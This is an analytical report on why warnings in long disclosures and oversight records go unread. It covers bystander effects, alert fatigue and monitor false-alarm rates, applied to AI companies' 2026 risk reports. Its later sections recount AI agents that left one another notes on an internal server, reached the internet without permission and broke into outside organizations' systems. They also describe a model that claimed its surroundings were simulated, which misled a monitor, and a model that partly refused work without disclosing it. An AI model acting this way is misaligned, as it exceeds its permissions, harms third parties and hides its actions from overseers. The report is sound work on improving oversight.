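Everyone in these experiments knew about the task and knew that the others did too. Readers of a long report are often unsure about both. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016) tested how much such knowledge matters. According to Behavioral Scientist, participants imagined they were merchants in a market whose owner sometimes needed help. A merchant who volunteered gave up half a day's earnings, but if nobody volunteered, the owner fined every merchant a full day's earnings.

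Participants tended to volunteer when a messenger told them privately that the owner needed help. They tended to leave it to another merchant when they learned that he also knew but believed he was the only one. If they learned that he knew they had been told, they tended to volunteer again, but one more layer of knowledge tended to make them hold back. When a loudspeaker told everyone at once, the rate of volunteering was between these high and low rates.

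Merchants showed the classic effect of group size only with the loudspeaker, volunteering less readily in groups of five than in pairs. With private messages, group size made little or no difference. So a larger group may not by itself weaken people's sense of duty. People seem to hold back when they expect somebody else to feel obliged to act. The stakes were imaginary, and employees rarely work through four layers of who knows what, but the first two layers are common in an office.

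When one report would be enough, an announcement that helps people object together can therefore make each of them less likely to report, because each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. A company could avoid this by letting every reader believe she had the only copy, but that would be dishonest, and if it worked, 200 people might file the same report.

Readers are even less likely to act when they overestimate how many others have noticed a fault. Suppose that 200 employees receive a report and each has a 2 percent chance of noticing a subtle error in it, so that four notice on average. If those four knew that only four people had seen the error, then in the volunteer's dilemma, with *c*/*b* still at 0.2, each would act 42 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one acted would be 88 percent. If each instead assumes that all 200 have seen it, each acts 0.8 percent of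 the time, and the chance that any of the four acts is about 3 percent.

Real people would probably do better than that. At the 20 percent rate typical of Kopányi-Peuker's larger groups, at least one of the four would report the fault 59 percent of the time. That is still well below 88 percent, because far more people were on the distribution list than understood the problem. The result that losses level off holds only if everyone on the list knows about the fault.

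### Open secrets at work

Telling a manager about a problem is closer to using oversight records than helping a stranger is. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, asked why managers can be unaware of problems that all their staff know about. They proposed that when more employees have a piece of information, each one feels less responsible for passing it on.

Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) summarizes three tests of this effect. In a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, employees were less willing to raise a problem when they thought their colleagues also knew about it. Experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults had similar results. The results held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good. A company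 could therefore address fear and futility, the obvious alternative explanations for silence at work, and still have this problem.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be especially likely when an employee's coworkers had good relationships with managers, and their studies supported this. An employee can more easily assume that somebody else will raise a matter if several of her coworkers have lunch with the boss every week than if none of them can get his attention. Many of the people allowed to read an AI company's unredacted risk report probably work there and know its leaders fairly well, so they could leave an objection to one another more easily than most readers could. Making leaders more approachable might even add to the problem, although it would also make speaking up easier.

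The survey can't show what caused the silence, and the larger of the two experiments asked people to respond to an imagined scenario. All three studies also measure what an individual does, which again differs from whether anyone in a group acts. If ten employees decide independently and each has a 20 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent, which is higher than for a single employee with an 80 percent chance. But their decisions aren't independent if they all believe the boss must already know.

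### Two doctors and one abnormal scan

One piece of medical evidence that two recipients can be worse than one is less direct than it seems. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* (Wright, Lennox and colleagues, 2020) describes an intervention that "trialled" notifying two clinicians of an abnormal result, and reports that follow-up fell because each clinician believed the other would do it. The study it cites for this was not a trial.

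That study, *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009), tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans and X-rays at a veterans' medical center in Houston and its satellite clinics. The system always alerted the person who had ordered the test. It also alerted the patient's regular doctor if someone else, such as a trainee or a specialist, had ordered it. The study did not randomly assign cases to one alert or two. The system sent two alerts when more than one clinician was already looking after the patient, and results might be missed more often in such cases regardless of the number of alerts.

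Four weeks later, 8.7 percent of the results with two alerts had received no follow-up, compared with 6.6 percent of those with one. Chance could easily explain this gap (*p* = 0.17). After the researchers adjusted for factors such as the type of scan and whether the radiologist had also phoned, the odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high with two alerts. The plausible range was 1.06 to 3.48 times, so the true difference could be very small.

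The finding is surprising because action by either clinician counted as follow-up, so two people could act and they still did no better than one. After two weeks, neither clinician had opened the message in 24 percent of the cases with two alerts, while 12 percent of single alerts were unopened. Trainees' orders triggered a second alert, and trainees worked in the clinics for a day or less every two weeks, which may partly explain the gap. However, the gap remained after an adjustment for trainees.

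Singh and colleagues suggested that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. Their direct evidence was thin. When they phoned about missing follow-ups, seven clinicians said unprompted that the job was somebody else's. The study therefore shows an association that fits diffusion of responsibility, and Wright and colleagues overstated it when they presented both the trial and the explanation as fact.

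The study also found that clinicians failed to follow up 7.3 percent of the alerts that somebody had opened and 9.7 percent of those that nobody had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Getting someone to open an alert was not enough to ensure follow-up. Of the 92 patients whose results had no timely follow-up, 11 were newly diagnosed with cancer.

Among patients who were not soon admitted to the hospital, only 1.5 percent of alerts lacked follow-up when the radiologist also called, compared with 11.3 percent when the alert was only sent electronically. A call singles out one person, who then knows that the radiologist expects her to act. But radiologists probably called mainly about the most urgent findings, which doctors would have acted on quickly anyway.

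### What changes when one person is responsible

Singh and colleagues recommended that every institution decide and publicize whether the regular doctor or the person who ordered the test must act on an abnormal result. Many clinics seem not to have decided this. Clinicians interviewed by Wright and colleagues said there was no consistent rule, and *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a systematic review, found the same confusion among doctors, other staff and patients.

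The volunteer's dilemma shows why such a rule could work. Besides the equilibrium in which everyone acts with some probability, the game has others in which exactly one person acts. If everybody knows that the head of the monitoring team will handle a finding, she does best by handling it, since nobody else will, and the others gain nothing by doing it too. In theory, the chance that nobody acts falls from 20 percent to zero, and only one person bears the burden of acting. The company can get this result without shortening its distribution list, as long as everyone on the list knows who is responsible for handling findings.

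Making one named person responsible for a finding fails if that person has a reason not to act. A manager whose own product launch would be delayed may decide that she has more to lose than to gain by acting, and naming her does not reduce what she would lose. She will then do nothing, and her 199 colleagues will leave the matter to her because it is officially hers. If nobody had been named, one of them might have spoken up. The choice of person therefore matters as much as naming one, and a company would be unwise to choose someone whom the finding embarrasses.

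An owner can also be ill, overworked or on vacation. Wright and colleagues' interviewees warned against relying on one person who might be unavailable and favored making more than one person responsible. This need not recreate the problem of the two doctors if responsibility passes from one person to the next in a fixed order. Suppose an owner acts 85 percent of the time, and an equally reliable backup checks after a week and steps in if the owner has done nothing. If their failures are independent, the chance that neither acts is about 2 percent. If both receive the same message on the same day and neither knows who goes first, they face the volunteer's dilemma again.

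Some experimental evidence supports telling people in sequence. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, another systematic review, describes a randomized trial in which researchers searched medical records for patients whose follow-up was late. They emailed the clinician, then telephoned, and finally told the clinical director. They needed the later steps because clinicians often failed to respond to the warnings. Patients got more timely follow-up and diagnosis as a result. Unlike the Houston study, this was a trial, but it tested the search, the reminders and the director's involvement together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

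## What happens when there is more to read than anyone can read, and which formats help?

Naming an owner for each finding does little good if that person receives more findings than they can read. Disclosure overload occurs when readers get more information than they can read or weigh, and sending the records to more people doesn't give any of them more time. Overload mainly weakens the first two steps toward a correction, because people skip the relevant record or skim past the fault.

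### The size of the pile

The table of contents of Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, lists sections up to page 102. The August report has 186 pages, which would take a little over nine hours to read at three minutes a page. If all 200 employees who must receive the unredacted version read every page, they would spend about 1,860 hours in total, roughly one person's working year. The next report would follow within six months.

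Even a committed reader can find disclosures hard to get through. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi worked through the August report section by section. The post praised the company for disclosing so much, but called the report rough to get through and apologized in advance for any misreadings.

The raw records are too long for people to read in full. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At five minutes a run, one full-time reader would have needed nearly six years. Another search covered about 133 million exchanges between contractors and Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. At one minute each, a full-time reader would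 need more than 1,100 years. Software therefore has to read the records first, and people see only what it flags.

### Rare faults and false alarms

In six of the 141,006 test runs, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. To use invented rates, suppose an automated monitor catches nearly all such runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag the six bad runs and about 1,410 harmless ones. Only about 0.4 percent of the flags would be correct, and reading all 1,416 at five minutes each would take about 118 hours.

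In general, if *m* of *N* runs are bad, and a monitor catches a share *s* of the bad runs and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are real is

*sm* / [*sm* + *f*(*N* − *m*)]

When bad runs are very rare, almost everything depends on *f*. The table keeps *s* close to 100 percent.

| Share of harmless runs that the monitor flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Reading time |
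|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,416 | 0.4% | 118 hours |
| 0.1% | 147 | 4% | 12 hours |
| 0.01% | 20 | 30% | under 2 hours |

At the 1 percent rate, a reader reviews 235 false alarms, or almost 20 hours of work, for each real case. By then she may be dismissing flags after a few seconds. If the company divides the flags among 30 people, each has about four hours of reading, but if it sends all 30 the whole list, each has 118 hours and may rely on colleagues to read part of it.

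A company can use a stricter filter to reduce the number of flags people must read, but the filter may also discard real cases. thezvi notes that the second filter in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true alarms. In the invented example, a filter that strong would reduce the 1,410 false alarms to about eight. If it also discarded half the bad runs, 11 flags would remain, which someone could read in under an hour.

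That might be a poor trade-off. Four of the six bad runs affected the same organization, and the other two affected one organization each. If the filter has a 50 percent chance of dropping each bad run, independently of the others, the chance that at least one run from each of the three incidents survives is 15/16 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 23 percent.

thezvi worries less about a filter that makes random mistakes than one that makes predictable mistakes, because a recurring problem will eventually get through a random filter to readers. If the filter always discards the same kind of problem, people who read only the surviving flags will never find out. A company can check for this by having someone read a random sample of what the filter discards.

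Searching is much easier when people know what they are looking for. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic began its search on July 23 and identified all three of its own incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. A monitor that has to catch problems nobody has thought of can't be as specific, so it will usually raise more false alarms.

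### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, a long-standing problem in hospitals, is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after receiving many that didn't matter. Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues held focus groups with 44 staff at two US veterans' medical centers (*Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, 2011), and the most common complaint was the number of alerts. One clinician reported getting 60 to 70 a day and spending two to three minutes on each, which adds up to 2 to 3.5 hours a day on top of seeing patients. Another had counted 150 on a fairly regular day.

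Many of these alerts were about matters somebody else was handling. One clinician complained that every department expected primary care to be its backup, and thought the workload would halve if surgeons and others handled their own alerts. Adding a second recipient can protect against the first one's mistakes, but it also takes attention the second person needs for her own cases.

Sending fewer alerts would solve only part of the problem. Participants also wanted protected time to deal with alerts and a way to track unfinished work. Some asked for features the software already had. One participant, after eight years in the job, had learned only the day before how to sort alerts by patient.

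Overload also appears in investigations of actual harm. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 88 internal reviews of late diagnoses in the veterans' health system, 55 of them involving cancer. The median delay, where it could be measured, was six months. In 34 reviews, someone had received a notification and not acted on it. Twenty involved notification fatigue or information overload, compared with 11 that involved unclear responsibility. One clinician covering for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal test result.

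Powell and colleagues examined only cases that had gone wrong, so their figures can't show how often overload causes a delay or how many alerts are too many. But comparing overload with unclear responsibility suggests that a hospital could assign every result to someone and still miss many of them.

A reader can also open the right document and overlook the important part. An emergency doctor sent a colleague a note that put the abnormal scan findings in the body instead of the assessment, and the colleague read the note but missed them. In other cases, the crucial information was at the bottom of a screen or somewhere in hundreds of pages of scanned documents.

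### Reporting everything to be safe

People who write reports sometimes have good reasons to send too many. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and they may be fined if they fail to report a money launderer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how excessive fines lead banks to report too many transactions.

In a simplified version of the problem, a bank thinks a transaction has a chance *q* of being criminal. Reporting it costs the bank *k*, and failing to report a crime costs it a fine *F*. The bank is better off reporting whenever *qF* is greater than *k*, which means whenever *q* is above *k*/*F*. If a report costs $50 and the fine is $5,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.001 percent.

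At that point the bank reports almost everything, and the authorities know little more than if it had reported nothing. The bank may have had a good idea of which transactions looked worst, but the authorities can't tell that from a pile of identical reports. Takáts found that the available evidence fit his model, and he suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

An AI company would create the same incentive to over-report if it punished its monitoring team for every missed incident and never for a false alarm. Its leaders might do something similar in a public risk report, describing every weakness at the same length so that nobody could accuse them of hiding one. Lower penalties would reduce over-reporting, but they would also weaken the reason to look for problems at all. The company could also require people who report findings to rank them. If a monitoring team has to name the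 five findings that worry it most, readers see its judgment along with the records, and a manager can later ask why a serious case was not among the five.

### Specialists who read for everyone else

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) argued more broadly that laws requiring businesses and professionals to inform people, through documents such as loan terms and medical consent forms, mostly fail. A single disclosure is often too long and complicated to use. Even when disclosures are short, people receive too many to pay attention to more than a few.

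A common reply is that a disclosure can work without the public reading it, because specialists can read it and tell everyone else what matters. For AI risk reports, that seems more realistic than expecting ordinary users to read 186 pages.

The August report did attract such readers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published on ai.rud.is a day after the report came out, offered a condensed version for people who wanted to skip to what had changed. It noted that two of the four threat models (the kinds of danger Anthropic assesses) had moved up in severity, though neither above "low". Most news coverage led with the higher rating for misaligned models. The Next Web thought this was the wrong emphasis and led instead with an eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon filters. Someone who read only one summary would have gotten one editor's opinion of what was serious.

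Intermediaries also make mistakes. SiliconANGLE described two risk categories, one for catastrophic harms and one for smaller hazards, but the report has four threat models: misaligned models, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. When thezvi inferred that an unreleased model was several releases ahead of the public ones, a commenter replied that Anthropic's wording suggested a disappointing improvement. Comments like this can correct a summary, but only for people who read them.

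Some specialists can review a report more thoroughly because they have access to more information. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters because an early warning is useful only if people recognize it in time. The review appeared on November 5, almost three months after the report, when the next report could have been only days away.

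Relying on intermediaries also reduces the number of independent readers. If 10,000 people read the same summary, they all miss whatever its author missed, so together they are about as likely to spot a fault as one person. The reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is convincing only when several competent intermediaries look for different things and at least one can see what the public can't.

### A single grade

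The shortest summary is a grade. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. The cards became a standard example of disclosure that works, partly because anyone can read a letter grade while walking into a restaurant.

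In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) used better data and methods and found no support for the health benefit. They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the southern part of the state before the grading began, so hospitalizations there would have fallen afterward anyway. Other Southern California counties showed the same apparent improvement without changing their restaurant grading. Diners may still have found the cards useful, but the best-known evidence that a simple grade made people safer is no longer credible.

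Anthropic's overall ratings, such as "low" and "very low", are somewhat like restaurant inspection grades, except that the company rates itself. They also lack strict definitions, as thezvi complained. The Next Web reported that when Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, the company said its arguments probably still supported the old rating and the change reflected greater uncertainty. Someone who saw only the rating would probably conclude that the models had become more dangerous. A grade can alert busy readers to a change, but they need to see the reason alongside it.

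### Severity levels

Grading each finding separately is more useful to someone who has to decide what to read first. Anthropic did a version of this with the 133 million contractor exchanges, using Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. At five minutes each, those 92 transcripts would take about a working day to read.

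The random sample was a sensible check on the sorting, but it was small. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been harmful, a sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time. The result suggests that widespread misuse in that group is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few cases.

Sorting by severity can also hide findings that have no severity rating. Powell and colleagues describe a clinician who had set the software to send notifications only for abnormal results. One laboratory test had no cutoff for abnormal results, so the software sent no notification and the clinician missed the result. A company can avoid this by sending unrated findings to a person instead of treating them as harmless.

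Grouping related items also helps. One clinician who spoke to Hysong and colleagues wanted a single alert when several abnormal results for the same patient arrived together. The four test runs in which Claude attacked the same organization could likewise go to a reader as one item.

### What has changed since last time

Someone who knows the previous report mainly needs the differences, including any change in how the company measures risk. About two pages of Anthropic's August report cover changes to its policy, including two rewritten thresholds. One threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. A reader who learned only that the models were below the threshold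 would not know that the company had changed it.

A record of corrections can be equally valuable. The executive summary of Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". The company corrected the summary on June 25 and listed the correction at the front of the document, so anyone who had read only the summary could see what had been wrong with it.

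In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave the old rating, the new rating and the reason together. It said it now considered alignment risk low rather than very low because recent incidents had made the company less certain. An explanation like this takes two sentences and would prevent much of the confusion that a rating alone can cause.

Authors can list only the changes they know about. In February, Anthropic had not considered that the platforms its contractors used might be a source of risk, so a list of changes written then could not have included the missing filters. In August, the company disclosed the gap and revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". People who had relied on the February report needed that revision at least as much as the new findings.

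### Short and long versions

Shorter documents seem to help people use what they read. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, asked 235 people to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full impact assessment report, and others from a short card that listed the system's risks, benefits and safeguards in plain terms. AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public all finished faster and wrote better emails with the card.

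The researchers were testing their own design, and the task was to argue for a position. But an overseer often has to notice what a document leaves out, and someone with only a card might do worse at that. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which non-experts found a short description of an AI system easier to understand than a long one but trusted the system slightly less, which may not be a drawback for oversight.

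Many companies already publish short versions of long records. Anthropic (2026), for instance, summarizes its system cards on its Transparency Hub page. But when people write the two versions separately, the versions can be inconsistent, as the Mythos 5 summary and the section it summarized were.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this danger by generating both versions from the same data. The system collects published test results for 5,816 AI models and displays them in two modes. If a developer hasn't published its test settings, the research mode lists the missing ones. The summary mode, intended for regulators and other non-technical readers, displays a plain-language note that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. Readers of either mode can trace a headline score back to the particular test, subset of questions and scoring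 rule that produced it. The cards carry no letter grades or pass marks.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed policy specialists, who wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. One thought the cards saved a huge amount of time. The researchers have not yet systematically tested whether the cards help readers make better decisions.

Missing information may be a greater obstacle than poor presentation. In the collection, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and test, outsiders supplied about 17 percent of these settings on average and developers supplied none. A better layout can make these gaps obvious, but only the tester can supply the missing settings.

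### AI systems as readers

An AI system can read far more than a person can. For the August risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft chapter on misaligned models misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Claude took 24 minutes, and its published review fills about two pages.

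Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, which let them judge whether the chapter's arguments were sound. Claude could also compare those arguments with the underlying records.

Claude called the chapter candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. It found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had repeatedly failed, and that some tests had leaked into that data. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when Anthropic could have given a less specific account. The review also revealed that senior people at the company had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

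These criticisms are useful for the public to know, and a reader might not have guessed them from the rest of the chapter, but they had less effect on the chapter itself. Anthropic called them fair and wrote that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. If a company runs a 24-minute review a few weeks before publication, it has plenty of time to make revisions.

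Claude began by disclosing its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. Anthropic had also trained Claude, set the question, decided what Claude could see and controlled whether anyone would read the answer. The public would most need a trustworthy review if Claude were misaligned in the way the chapter tries to rule out, but Claude's review would be least trustworthy in that case.

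The criticisms are still useful because a person with access to the same records can check whether the data mechanism failed, whatever Claude's motives were. Claude's general verdict that the chapter was candid is much harder to check and so deserves less weight. Its willingness to criticize is only weak evidence of independence, because a deceptive model could include a few criticisms to seem honest.

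Anthropic also relies on Claude models at several stages of its oversight. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 monitor the company's AI agents, Sonnet 5 screened the contractor exchanges, and Mythos 5 reviewed the risk assessment. Models from the same developer may well share blind spots. A model from another company would probably add more than another Claude model, if Anthropic were willing to show it the records.

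Outsiders can use AI readers too. According to the August report, a METR staff member who probed Anthropic's monitoring found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those the company already knew about. At first thezvi took this as good news. Claude Opus, which was helping to edit the post, pointed out that the finding was less reassuring than it looked, because it meant Anthropic had been operating with worse weaknesses it already knew about, and thezvi agreed.

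People still find problems by reading records themselves. During an experiment on how training data can make models misaligned, Claude partly refused to do the work and did not make this clear. Anthropic discovered the refusals three days later, when someone went through the notebook by hand.

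## What happened in 2026 when AI companies' own records held the warning?

Three days was quick for 2026. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, more serious faults went uncorrected for weeks or months, although the companies already held much of the evidence. Such delays can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the fault | Better monitoring; more readers would make no difference |
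| A record existed, but no person or software read it | A reader for that record |
| Somebody read it, but the people who needed it never got it | Wider or better-aimed distribution |
| Many people had it, and each left it to the others | A named owner |

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant the agents to complete a hacking test offline, each on its own, but they went looking for the answers on the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on August 26 with a much longer technical report.

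Warning signs had appeared more than six weeks before the break-in. During training runs in May, agents began leaving one another notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. Some also used the server to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not given them access. The table traces the warnings from that point, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Warning | Who had it | What they did |
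|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Unclear; the activity continued |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious scanning of the internal network | Responders, who traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert after heavy agent activity had crashed the server | Responders and the leaders in charge of incidents | Took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed testing on July 7 |
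| July 16 | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Everyone | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's security staff | Stopped the tests, linked them to the break-in on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |

Responders investigated the June 27 alert and correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the on-call staff made the wrong decision. This doesn't fit the pattern of everyone waiting for someone else to act. Assigning an owner would have changed the outcome only if the owner had judged the danger better, or had known about the late-May sighting and taken the alert more seriously because of it.

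The events of July 5 look more like a failure to share information. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI wrote that its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Staff erased the board by accident when they rebuilt the server. Because the leaders didn't understand that the board mattered, they had little reason to check whether the agents could make another. The agents had made another by July 8, one day after testing resumed, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11.

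The late-May sighting is harder to classify because OpenAI's descriptions of it don't indicate whom the team told. The team may have kept it to themselves, in which case too few people knew, or posted it in a busy channel where nobody took it up, in which case the problem was that nobody was responsible for acting on it.

Wider sharing might have helped somebody connect the warnings. Suppose a company has 500 people, and three separate warnings each go to 10 of them, chosen at random. The expected number of people who get all three is 500 × (10/500)³, or 0.004, so almost certainly nobody sees them all. If each warning goes to 200 people, about 32 of them get all three. The company could also send every warning to one person whose job is to look for connections. That is probably the better choice, because real warnings don't go to people at random, and the 32 might never read the three messages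 together. But the company has to appoint that person, and the teams have to know that she wants to hear about something as odd as agents leaving notes on a server.

The case therefore supports wider sharing of records and clearer responsibility for acting on them about equally. OpenAI's remedies focus more on responsibility, with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

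Some of the agents' written reasoning also held plain warnings, but nobody was reading it. OpenAI's software monitored such reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it did not run on these tests. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. A page also does not guarantee a response, as the June 27 alert had already shown.

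### "Should have" and "could have"

OpenAI wrote in its summary that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the introduction to its full report it wrote that the same signals "could have triggered an earlier response". "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" means that OpenAI fell short of a standard, which raises the question of who was responsible for meeting it.

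The difference may only reflect two people editing two documents. Still, the version that more people will read is the less guarded one, and a reader might expect the opposite from a company. The summary also states outright that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

However, the summary leaves out the June 27 alert. None of the 16 entries in its timeline covers that day, when responders found the message board and on-call staff let the test continue. Someone who read only the summary would see the franker admission but not the decision that makes it most troubling, so readers need both documents to hold OpenAI to account for the delay.

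Outsiders have not independently established who at OpenAI knew what. The public account is essentially the company's own, although OpenAI hired outside security experts to validate its key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their investigation focused on how the agents behaved between June 26 and July 13, so the late-May sighting fell outside its dates and the staff's decisions were not its main subject.

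### Anthropic's unread test runs

No one at Anthropic noticed when Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests, and there was no alert like the one on June 27. The transcripts recorded what the models did, and in some runs the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic had been monitoring its staff's use of coding agents, but it admitted on August 31 that this work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, and for the rest it generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterward.

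Sampling is a poor way to catch rare problems. Anthropic eventually identified seven bad runs. A hypothetical random check of 1 percent of all runs would have had about a 7 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 10 percent would have had about a 52 percent chance. This calculation favors Anthropic because it assumes that tests built by outside partners were as likely to be checked as any others.

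Nobody else was likely to raise the alarm. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, but the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, according to Anthropic's July 30 report. Rep. Casar's office later said that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The warning was missed mostly because nobody read the record. Sending the transcripts to more employees would have achieved little, since nobody could have read them all by hand. The approach that worked was to check a defined set of records for one thing, whether any test that should have been offline had reached the internet.

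It may also have been unclear who was responsible for checking. Irregular, the company that built the tests, and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This resembles the two doctors who receive the same abnormal scan, although there is no direct evidence that either company was relying on the other to check. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way to treat a shared duty.

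All four incidents that Anthropic eventually found took place in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web, in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, attributed the incidents to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four independent failures of the models. That fairly describes how Claude got online, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left the transcripts unread. Anthropic later acknowledged that it also doesn't excuse what the models did once online.

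Anthropic later tested whether automated monitors would have recognized the fault. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning after a run has ended, would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the claim as true. Having software read the records would therefore have solved most of the problem, but not all of it.

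### The fourth incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, disclosed a fourth break-in that the July search had missed. It happened in January, three months before the earliest one in the first report. In its hurry to disclose, Anthropic had used AI agents to work out which transcripts to examine, and the agents overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which was going to investigate the incidents.

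To give METR a complete set of records, Anthropic had to work out what a complete set was, and that exposed the gap in its own search. METR didn't need to read the records for this to happen. Emailing the July report to more people would be unlikely to have the same benefit, because sending it wouldn't require anyone to check what it left out.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is reassuring as long as Claude is good at recognizing misconduct by other Claude models.

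The second look also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude kept saying it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that the models had acted recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

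In one experiment, researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and reran it from points within the original transcript. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The first account was therefore wrong about something important for almost six weeks. Waiting for the full analysis would have avoided the error, but it would also have left three victims unaware of the break-ins and given other companies no reason to check their own tests. Publishing quickly and correcting later seems better, provided the correction reaches the people who read the first version.

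Anthropic's agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and access to employees, who may share confidential information with it. If METR asks those employees who was supposed to read the transcripts, it could answer a question that the outside inquiry at OpenAI did not pursue.

### How one disclosure led to another

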